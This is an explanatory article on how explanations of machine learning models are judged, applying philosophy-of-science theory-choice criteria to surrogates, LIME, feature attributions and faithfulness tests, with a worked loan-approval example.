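# Explanatory Virtues in Explainable AI: How Global and Local Explanations of Machine Learning Models Are Judged

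## Global and local explanations, and the criteria for choosing between theories

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that produces explanations of what machine learning models compute in general and why they give particular outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, outlines how one main kind of machine learning, supervised learning, works. Developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them, or old loan applications marked with whether the applicant repaid. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the gap between its outputs and the recorded answers.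 The developers test the finished model on examples they kept out of the training. A model that does well on these generalises.

A trained model is a function that returns an output for any input, and nobody chose that function. If it has only a handful of parameters, a person can work it out on paper. But a large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a developer can print out every one without learning why the network rejected one applicant and accepted the next.

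People want explanations for different reasons. An applicant rejected by a bank may want to know what would have changed the decision. Engineers want to find and fix faults. Lawmakers want an account of the whole system. The European Union's AI Act, while still a proposal, required documentation for high-risk systems. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares this documentation to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists active ingredients, doses and side effects.

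Explainers also differ in what they can find out about a model. Some have black-box access, which means they can only feed it inputs and read its outputs. Others can inspect the parameters, and a few know how the developers trained the model. Räz warns that even if an applicant has no interest in the parameters for their own sake, the best explanation of why she was refused may still have to draw on them, and may tell her something that no black-box method could.

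### The forms an explanation can take

A global explanation explains how a model behaves over all its inputs, while a local explanation explains one prediction for one input. Local explanations are easier to get right, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves one version of this. For any fixed limit on an explanation's complexity, the average error of the best local explanations is no greater than the error of the best global one. Intuitively, a global explanation can be applied to a single neighbourhood of inputs, so a local explanation made for that neighbourhood need not do worse. The paper also derives how much complexity each kind needs. For a global explanation, the required complexity grows exponentially with the number of input features. For a local one, if the number of features is fixed, it grows only with the logarithm of the steepest rate at which the model's output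 can change divided by the acceptable error. However, a local explanation doesn't describe how the model behaves on distant inputs.

Global and local explanations come in several forms. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer), that researchers build to imitate the model they want to explain. Surrogates are usually global, but one fitted to the inputs around a single case is local. A *rule* pairs a condition with an output, as in "if income is at least 90, approve". A single rule that applies to the case being explained is a local explanation, while a set of rules that together determine the output for every input is a global one. A *feature attribution* is a local explanation that scores each input feature, such as income or debt, for its part in the prediction. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods for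 computing these scores.

A *counterfactual explanation*, which is also local, states a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Räz arrives at it by narrowing a question. "Why did this person get this prediction?" is open-ended, and in principle the model's whole history is relevant to it. "Why refusal, as opposed to approval?" concerns only what separates the two outputs. "Which inputs close to this one get approval?" is narrower still, and answering it is enough for a person who wants the easiest way to a different decision. Räz considers the open-ended question legitimate too, at least where the model is simple, and so rejects some writers' view that every explanation answers a question of the form "Why this, as opposed to that?"

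Mechanistic interpretability studies the causal workings inside neural networks. One kind of explanation it uses is the *circuit*, a part of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), researchers usually match groups of neurons to the variables of a small causal model that people can understand, and assert that intervening on the neurons corresponds to intervening on the variables. Such an explanation is global because it covers one behaviour across all the inputs that trigger it, though it leaves out the rest of the network. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to interpret these items one by one.

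### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a model uses two features, an applicant's income and existing debt, both in whole thousands, to decide whether to approve a loan. It approves the loan if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20, or if income is at least 90, whatever the debt. Otherwise it refuses. One hundred people apply.

| Income | Debt below 20 | Debt 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
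| Below 50 | 20 applicants, refused | 20 applicants, refused |
| 50 to 89 | 20 applicants, approved | 20 applicants, refused |
| 90 or more | 10 applicants, approved | 10 applicants, approved |

The model approves 40 of the 100. Applicant A, with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, is one of them, and she qualifies under the first condition only. Applicant B has an income of 95 and a debt of 30. His debt rules out the first condition, but his income is enough for the second. (The ten applicants in the bottom left cell meet both.)

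This model is small enough for anyone to read, so no bank would commission an explanation of it. That also makes it a good test case, because readers can check any proposed explanation against the model.

A's approval has more than one true explanation. One is that the model approves everyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt below 20. Another is that it would have refused her if her debt had been 25. She may have time for only one of them. Explanations of large networks can also contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model with inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid. Without agreed criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can only suspend judgement or go by taste.

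### Theory choice and Kuhn's five criteria

Philosophers of science have an older version of this problem, which they call theory choice: given two theories of the same phenomena, which should one prefer, and for what reasons? A property that gives such a reason is an explanatory virtue. (Philosophers also write "theoretical virtue", or simply "criterion".)

The best-known list of criteria comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in his 1977 collection *The Essential Tension*, he answered critics who accused him of reducing scientific change to mob psychology by arguing that scientists share standards for judging theories. He named five, though he did not think the list complete. A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both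 with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, with consequences well beyond the observations that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading to new phenomena or to relations nobody had noticed.

He also made the more contentious claim that two scientists can accept all five standards, look at the same evidence, and reasonably choose different theories. He gave two reasons, and the rivalry between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy illustrates both.

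One reason is that each criterion is imprecise. For example, whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depends on the kind of simplicity a scientist has in mind. Computing where a planet would be on a given night, which was astronomers' job, took as much work with Copernicus's system as with Ptolemy's. But to account for the broad pattern of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

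The other ground is that the criteria conflict. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which explained falling stones and water pumps and required an earth at rest. Accuracy could not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Accuracy can also favor different theories for different phenomena. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do, but only the phlogiston theory could account for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Kuhn still regarded accuracy as the nearest thing to a decisive criterion, but he denied that it was sufficient.

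Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, clarifies this argument. He observes that one can always replace an imprecise criterion with two precise ones, for instance "needs few circles" and "needs little computation" in place of "simple". That removes the ambiguity but adds another criterion to weigh against the others, so the real difficulty is the weighing. Okasha also makes clear that Kuhn conceded that if one theory is better than another on every criterion, no rational scientist chooses the worse one. Kuhn's point is that many different ways of weighing the criteria meet this minimal requirement and that nothing singles out one of them as correct.

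Lichtenstein explains the disagreements without appealing to the weights. Using cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and from twentieth-century geology and biology, Lichtenstein argues that scientists who seem to differ over which theory is currently best often differ over which will be best later, or over which data matter most. The first kind of difference hardly applies to A's loan, because an explanation of her approval is not a research programme whose prospects anyone has to judge. The second does apply, because a regulator and an applicant can easily disagree about which of a model's decisions are most important to get right.

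### Sorting the virtues

Kuhn listed his five criteria without grouping them. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, extends the list to twelve and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | What it concerns | Virtues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | How well the theory accounts for the evidence | Evidential accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth |
| Coherential | How well its parts fit one another and other warranted beliefs | Internal consistency, internal coherence, universal coherence |
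| Aesthetic | How pleasing it is, and how much it explains for its content | Beauty, simplicity, unification |
| Diachronic | How it fares over time | Durability, fruitfulness, applicability |

A theory is causally adequate if the causes it names could plausibly produce the effects. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as Keas illustrates with continental drift. Alfred Wegener's theory fitted the matching coastlines and fossils of separate continents, but he couldn't explain what moved the continents, and critics held this against the theory for decades. Geologists accepted the revised theory, plate tectonics, in the late 1960s because of new evidence from the sea floor, though it still lacked a plausible cause. So a theory can be accepted for its accuracy before it is causally adequate.

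The first three classes are in descending order of epistemic weight, meaning how much they usually count as evidence that a theory is true. Keas allows that the aesthetic virtues might have no such weight of their own, and the philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose classification he builds on, left them out as too problematic. Keas keeps them partly because he sees simplicity and unification as two ways for a theory to explain more relative to its content. A simpler theory explains the same facts with less content, while a more unifying one explains more kinds of facts with the same content.

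Bas van Fraassen draws a different distinction, between epistemic virtues, which bear on what to believe, and pragmatic virtues, which are reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. The distinction comes from his wider view of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that someone who accepts a theory need believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that its claims about observable things are true. She may stay agnostic about unobservable things such as electrons. Acceptance also involves a commitment to keep working within the theory, and usefulness can properly count as a reason for that commitment. On this view, a theory's simplicity may be an excellent reason to work with it without being a reason to believe it.

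Van Fraassen's critics doubt that he can keep the two sides apart. In a co-written essay, the philosopher Kitcher poses a dilemma for him. If only the questioner's context and interests determine whether an explanation is good, then anything can explain anything. If he adds constraints to prevent this, he admits that theories have an objective virtue beyond fit with the phenomena. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* defends the view that science aims at theories with the virtues, and argues that people who think science aims at truth should accept this too.

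Someone with only black-box access to a machine learning model is roughly in the position van Fraassen describes. She can check whether an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, but she can't observe whether its claims about the model's internals are true. Someone who can inspect and alter the network has less reason to remain agnostic about those claims.

### From theories of nature to explanations of models

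*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) applies these criteria to XAI by treating the explanation as the theory. For a global explanation, the observations are the way the model works and its parameters. For a local explanation, they also include the input's feature values and the model's prediction. In the loan case, a global explanation must fit the two conditions for approval. An explanation of A's approval must also fit her income of 60, her debt of 10 and the fact that the model approved her.

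The observations do not include the true state of the world. Suppose A takes the loan and never repays it. The model's prediction was bad, but an explanation that correctly states why the model approved her is no worse, because an accurate explanation of a model also reproduces its mistakes.

Zukerman follows Keas's classes with some changes. She adds a fifth class, coverage, for virtues that concern how many and what kinds of cases an explanation accounts for, and moves unification into it. She also applies van Fraassen's division between epistemic and pragmatic virtues. She treats evidential and diachronic virtues as epistemic, coverage and aesthetic virtues as pragmatic, and coherential virtues as a mix of the two. Among the coherential virtues, consistency, whether internal or with other warranted beliefs, is epistemic, while conservativeness, which is making a surprising output less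 surprising to someone with given beliefs, is pragmatic.

Philosophers have used the same name for different criteria. Zukerman's tables show that one author uses "precision" to mean accuracy and another uses it to mean causal adequacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it in a third sense, to mean how narrowly an explanation's predictions concentrate on particular outcomes.

Zukerman finds that several virtues do not apply to local explanations. She excludes causal adequacy because an explanation does not cause the model or its outputs. She also excludes refutability, the requirement that some imaginable event would show the theory false, because a local explanation concerns a single output of a particular model. She keeps the part of explanatory depth that concerns what-if questions and discards the part that concerns causes. The diachronic virtues, such as fruitfulness, apply at most to the method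 that generates the explanations, as does agreement with established practice in the field.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to the opposite view for mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation in that field as valid only if it is falsifiable, traces a step-by-step causal chain, concerns the network itself, and refers to things that really exist inside it. Among valid explanations, they name fruitfulness as one of the three virtues that matter most, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary, roughly, if adjusting it to fit awkward new data makes it worse. They also deny that any virtue on their list is merely pragmatic, since they define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth.

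Some of this disagreement arises because the explanations have different subjects. Zukerman's examples are local explanations of regression models and decision trees, in which a user reads a short text about why the model gave one output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind hypotheses about the insides of neural networks, which researchers test by interfering with the network. But the difference in subject does not account for all of the disagreement, and Zukerman's reason looks weak on causal adequacy. Copernicus's theory does not cause the planets to move either. The criterion is whether the causes that a theory names could produce the effects. An explanation of A's approval does name something like causes, her income and her debt, since a large enough change in her debt would change the decision.

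Refutability is harder to judge because it depends on the form of the explanation. "With a debt of 25 the model would have refused you" is clearly refutable, since anyone with access to the model can test it by entering an income of 60 and a debt of 25. A feature attribution that gives A's income a score of 0.6 and her debt a score of 0.4 is harder to refute, because it is not obvious which output, for which input, would prove those scores wrong. Zukerman's doubt therefore has force against feature attributions but very little against counterfactuals or rules.

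Fruitfulness depends in the same way on what one is explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as success on data that were not available when someone made the explanation, and they compare it to a model's score on held-out test examples. There is almost no later data on which to test a note to A about her own loan, but a surrogate for the whole loan model can be tested on each new applicant for as long as the bank stays in business.

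## Accuracy as agreement between an explanation and the model

To test a surrogate for the loan model on new applicants, the bank runs both on each application and counts how often the outputs match. The share of matches is the surrogate's *fidelity*, the usual measure of accuracy for a global explanation. For a model f, a surrogate T and N test inputs,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[T(x)=f(x)]$$

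where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they differ. Here is how four candidate rules do on the hundred applicants.

| Rule | Applicants it gets wrong | Fidelity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | All 40 whom the model approves | 60% | 0 |
| Approve if income is at least 50 | 20 with incomes of 50 to 89 and debts of 20 or more | 80% | 0.80 |
| Approve if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20 | 10 with incomes of 90 or more and debts of 20 or more | 90% | 0.86 |
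| The full rule, with both conditions for approval | None | 100% | 1 |

The rule "refuse everyone" explains nothing, but it scores 60% because the model refuses 60 of the hundred applicants. This problem gets worse as the outputs become more lopsided. If a fraud detector flags one payment in a thousand, a rule that flags none agrees with it 99.9% of the time. For models with two outputs, researchers therefore often report the F1 score, shown in the last column. In the loan case, it is twice the number of applicants whom both the rule and the model approve, divided by the sum of the rule's approvals and the model's approvals, so a rule that approves nobody scores zero.

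### Extracting a small tree from a large model

An obvious way to build a surrogate is to label the training examples with the model's outputs and fit a decision tree to them. But each question in the tree divides the examples, so a few levels down there may be only a handful left from which to choose the next question. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) avoids this problem by generating new inputs, using a method that needs only black-box access to the model.

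1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs, so as to be able to produce realistic invented ones at will.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives every input the model's most common output.
3. At each endpoint of the tree, generate inputs that would arrive there, run the model on them, and find the question that best separates its outputs.
4. Add the question that separates them best overall, then repeat step 3 until the tree reaches a size limit or no question helps.
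5. Compare the finished tree with the model on inputs held out from the start.

The method scores each question by how much it reduces Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each output. It averages the impurity after a question over the tree's endpoints, weighted by how many inputs reach each one. The loan model approves 40% of applicants and refuses 60%, so the impurity starts at 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. Asking whether income is at least 50 lowers it to 0.27, compared with 0.30 for an income of at least 90 and 0.40 for debt below 20. The method therefore asks about an income of 50 first, which gives the rule with 80% fidelity. Among applicants who pass that threshold, the debt question reduces impurity most, and adding it gives the rule with 90% fidelity. Asking those with debts of 20 or more whether their income is at least 90 completes the full rule. An explainer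 who wants a shorter tree can stop earlier and accept the errors.

Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, on all twelve problems tested. On the six classification problems, the gain in F1 ranged from 0.003 to 0.082. These results date from 2017 and come from medical datasets of 97 to 569 records, so they are weak evidence about models of today's size. A later method by Evans and colleagues evolves a population of trees, selecting for both agreement with the model and small size. According to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), its trees were about as accurate as other extracted models and much less complex.

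However, different trees can have high fidelity to the same model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. On average, two trees had the same question in the same place 52% of the time with 2,000 generated inputs per question, and 67% of the time with 20,000.

### Fidelity near a single input

A readable explanation will rarely match a complex model everywhere. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore require only that it match the model near the input being explained. They call this local fidelity, and their method, LIME, optimizes for it directly.

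Suppose a model has classified a book review as positive. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it fits a linear model, which gives each word a score and adds up the scores of the words present. The explanation is the set of scores. Formally, LIME picks

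$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here x is the original input, z an altered copy, and z′ the same copy written as a list of which words are present. G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from. The sum measures how badly a candidate g misses the model's outputs, with nearby copies counting most, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's experiments the penalty is a hard limit: any explanation with more than K words is out. The weights are

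$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. This test was possible because the classifiers were simple enough to read. Researchers don't have a similar list of correct features to check against for a large network.

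The answer depends on σ, which someone has to choose. For example, LIME could vary the income and debt of applicant B, who has an income of 95 and a debt of 30, instead of deleting words.

In a tiny neighbourhood, with incomes from 93 to 97 and debts from 28 to 32, the model approves every copy, so both features score zero. In a wider one, with incomes from 85 to 105 and debts from 25 to 35, some copies fall below the income threshold of 90, so income gets a positive score and debt still gets zero. When σ is so large that all hundred applicants count about equally, the result changes again. The model approves 60% of those with debts below 20 and 20% of the rest, so a linear fit that treats debt as either high or low gives high debt a score of −0.4. B would read that his debt had counted against him, even though the model ignores debt at an income of 95.

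Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the samples and reporting the estimate to the user. This would expose a bad fit in the widest neighbourhood. But fit can't be the only guide to choosing σ, because in the tiny neighbourhood the linear model fits perfectly and explains nothing. They also point out that the features an explanation is allowed to use may be too limited. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why, since the tone is in all of them.

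### A correct explanation of a wrong prediction

As with A's unpaid loan, fidelity does not depend on what actually happened. Bastani and colleagues tested their method on several problems, including a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) for prostate cancer. The forest's F1 score was 0.749 against the patients' true outcomes, while the tree they extracted from it scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. They also extracted trees from a diabetes forest whose F1 score against the true outcomes was only 0.24.

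Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad wolf-or-husky classifier to see whether explanations would expose its flaw. Its training set was 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. When it misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation was accurate even though the prediction was wrong, because the classifier had relied on the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

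A model can also give right answers for bad reasons. Another of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, which lack those headers, the same kind of classifier was right 57.3% of the time. An explanation that mentioned only theological vocabulary would have seemed more sensible but been less accurate.

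### Cases used to build the explanation and new ones

Suppose the bank builds its surrogate from 90 applicants, none of whom happens to have both a high income and a high debt. The rule "Approve if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20" then matches the model on all 90 but not on B. Even the result of a fair test on new applicants holds only while later applicants resemble those tested. If 40 of the next hundred have B's combination of income and debt, the rule's fidelity falls from 90% to 60%, though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

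Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success on new cases "fruitfulness" and use "accuracy" for the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built on. By these definitions, the fidelity that Bastani and colleagues measured on held-out patients is a kind of fruitfulness. The new cases may come from the same source as the original data, or researchers may look for cases where the explanation is likely to fail. For example, a suspicious auditor would check B's combination of income and debt.

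Zukerman sets fruitfulness aside as a virtue concerned with time, but much of this dispute disappears if fruitfulness is defined without reference to time. For a surrogate, the relevant question is whether an input was used to fit it, and anyone who can run the model can quickly generate unused inputs. An explainer can likewise test a LIME explanation on fresh copies of the original input. Zukerman's view applies best to explanations that involve no fitting, such as the note telling A that a debt of 25 would have meant refusal.

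### Whether an imperfect surrogate is an explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so any surrogate still used only as an explanation must misdescribe the model somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who can't tell whether her own explanation is wrong has no reason to trust it or the model. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions developers should instead build models that people can read. She thinks this usually sacrifices little accuracy. For example, a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system widely used in American courts.

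The first half of this dilemma holds in the loan case, because a bank that had the full rule could run it in place of the model and lose nothing. The second half is weaker, because the bank can run the 90% rule and the model on B's application and see that they disagree, so nobody has to guess whether the outputs match in a given case. The dilemma also assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input. The explanation "The model approves everyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt below 20" is correct for the 30 applicants it covers but gives no output for the other 70, so it could not replace the model even though it is never wrong.

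These replies don't answer Rudin's further objection that a surrogate can give the same outputs as the model while using different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would be false of the model. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions". The race example shows that a surrogate can approximate a model well without mirroring its computation, contrary to what Bastani and colleagues hold about trees. Checking which features a model uses requires a different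 kind of test from comparing outputs.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates by comparing them with scientific models. He restates the objection in three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the black box, it matches the black box imperfectly, and anything with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. He accepts the first two and rejects the third. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, a deliberate misrepresentation that philosophers call an idealisation. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is more accurate over a wider range, but a student who learns the ideal gas law still comes to understand something about gases.

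Simplicity alone doesn't make a falsehood an idealisation, so Fleisher looks for other signs too. Setting a factor to zero can signal that it makes no important difference, as with the interactions in the gas law. A scientist may also ignore a factor that does make a difference, in order to isolate another. For example, biologists who model why vampire bats share food assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually so they can focus on the long-term benefit of sharing. Fleisher finds all of these signs in LIME, which is simple, gives unimportant features a score of zero, and ignores large changes to the input because small ones are more useful to the person affected.

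But a zero in the gas law and an omission in the bat model mean opposite things, and someone reading LIME's output can't tell which kind she is looking at. If A's neighbourhood covers only debts from 5 to 15, her debt scores zero, even though a debt of 20 would have led to refusal. Fleisher accepts that such features are unimportant only locally. His defence works if the reader knows where the neighbourhood ends, as physicists know roughly when the gas law stops being accurate. It doesn't cover the race example, though. He holds that an explanation conveys causal patterns, in which changing one thing changes another. Changing a person's recorded race would change nothing in a model that never receives it, so he and Rudin could agree that this surrogate fails.

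Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concedes more to Rudin. He accepts that explanations, as philosophers of science have traditionally defined them, must be true, and that opaque models seldom allow such explanations. He thinks XAI should aim instead for understanding, which can rest on representations that are, in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, "true enough". A subway map distorts distances and the routes of tunnels, but it has to show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. Likewise, a surrogate should be as faithful as its purpose allows, with its limits fully disclosed. Practice falls short on disclosure, and Páez quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues, who complain that XAI generally avoids working out the range over which its approximations hold.

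Some philosophers reply that understanding *why* something happened does require truth. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a homeowner who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, and who may surely still understand the collapse. The two cases are compatible because the engineer has the right cause and a slightly inaccurate background theory, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause. Similarly, a linear approximation of a curved function can be slightly inaccurate and still identify the right cause, whereas the explanation "because they are black" gives the wrong one.

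Much of the field still holds explanations to Rudin's standard. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, describes a prevailing view that an explanation is good to the extent that it reflects causes inside the model. According to the study, explanations built only to meet that standard may be useless to readers, and those built only to be readable may have little to do with what the model did.

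In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher that science has never required its models to be strictly true, but she doesn't think the analogy with the gas law justifies every XAI method. She uses her framework to assess whether each method's distortions can form part of a successful idealisation or merely deceive. She finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are both subject to what she calls idealisation failure, and she suggests remedies.

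An explanation can deceive without stating anything false. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception and traces the problem to technical limitations, readers' cognitive biases and organisations' priorities. For example, a bank that does not want to disclose its debt limit could explain A's approval using a neighbourhood in which her income varies widely and her debt barely changes. Every score would be correct for that neighbourhood, but A would not find out about the limit until she borrowed another ten thousand.

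## Testing accuracy when the true explanation is unknown

As Rudin's race example shows, a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the process inside the model that produced the output. Several kinds of explanation are presented or read as descriptions of that process. A feature attribution that scores income above debt implies that the model relied more on income. A label on an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary implies that the network represents the labeled concept. When a language model writes out reasoning before its answer, readers naturally take the text as an account of how the model reached the answer.

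For a large network, nobody has a correct explanation to check such claims against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They cite the complaint that developers often respond by defining a property that their own method optimises and then scoring rival methods on it. Inspecting the explanations helps little, because an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which check for something that should happen if the explanation is faithful.

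### Deleting the features called important

If an attribution correctly identifies the pixels that made a model detect a pedestrian, removing those pixels should make the detection disappear. The deletion score, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines formally, measures this effect.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a baseline value, such as zero.
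3. Run the model on the altered image and record how strongly it still gives the original output.
4. Repeat with more pixels until none are left, plot the results, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because it means the output collapsed early.

A deletion score means little without a comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion scores for heatmaps of semiconductor wafers alongside the scores for deleting the same pixels in random order. For one network, the heatmap scored 0.544 and the random order 0.508, so the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest mattered less than pixels chosen at random. For another network, a small vision transformer, the heatmap scored 0.221 and the random order 0.480.

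The score also depends on the model's initial confidence. If deletion only lowers the output, a detection that starts at 0.3 can't have an area under its deletion curve above 0.3, however bad the ranking, while one that starts at 0.9 can. A method could therefore look more faithful on foggy images just because the detector's confidence is lower there. To control for this, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) sorts detections into bins by initial confidence and compares two sets of images only within a bin.

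A harder problem is that the result depends on the baseline, the value that replaces a deleted feature, and nothing about the model makes one baseline more correct than another. Replacing applicant A's debt of 10 with zero leaves her approved, so her debt appears irrelevant. Replacing it with 30 makes the model refuse her, so her debt appears essential.

A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several fixes. A method called ROAR retrains the model on altered images so that it is used to holes, but the retrained model is not quite the one that needed explaining. The developers of a later method, ROAD, showed that the shape of a hole can reveal the answer, as when a bird-shaped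 hole suggests a bird. ROAD fills the hole with estimated content instead of retraining the model. But filling holes realistically requires an accurate model of what real inputs look like, as *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) points out, and building one is hard.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency methods, feature attributions that highlight the important pixels of an image. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of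 them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. GradCAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output.

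Results were mixed for a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, even though the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero almost at once. For a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are w₁ and w₂, but the method's scores are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, which keeps the shape of the picture visible. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps, so a person judging by eye could easily accept either.

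A method may fail this test partly because of the images used. If a photograph contains a single bird against a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of the bird because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a version of the test in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label.

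Passing the test is also weak evidence. A procedure that turned a network's weights into arbitrary scores would pass, because different weights would give different scores, but it would explain nothing. Schuster and Boge treat the test as part of a broader requirement that a method give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. They regard this as necessary for trust, but accept that it does not ensure correctness and that several methods could agree on the same wrong explanation.

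### Cases built to have a known answer

The images with several objects also allow a more direct test. If researchers train one network to name the digit in a picture and another to name the shape beside it, they know which object each map should highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers that relied on at most ten words for the same purpose when they tested LIME.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic internal activity. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on the data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They measured explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the data that the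 autoencoder reproduces, and recovery, which is the share of true features that closely match some item in its dictionary.

When every feature was equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. Another, BatchTopK, recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. They found the common features and missed almost all the rare ones. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce a network's activity quite well using the wrong features.

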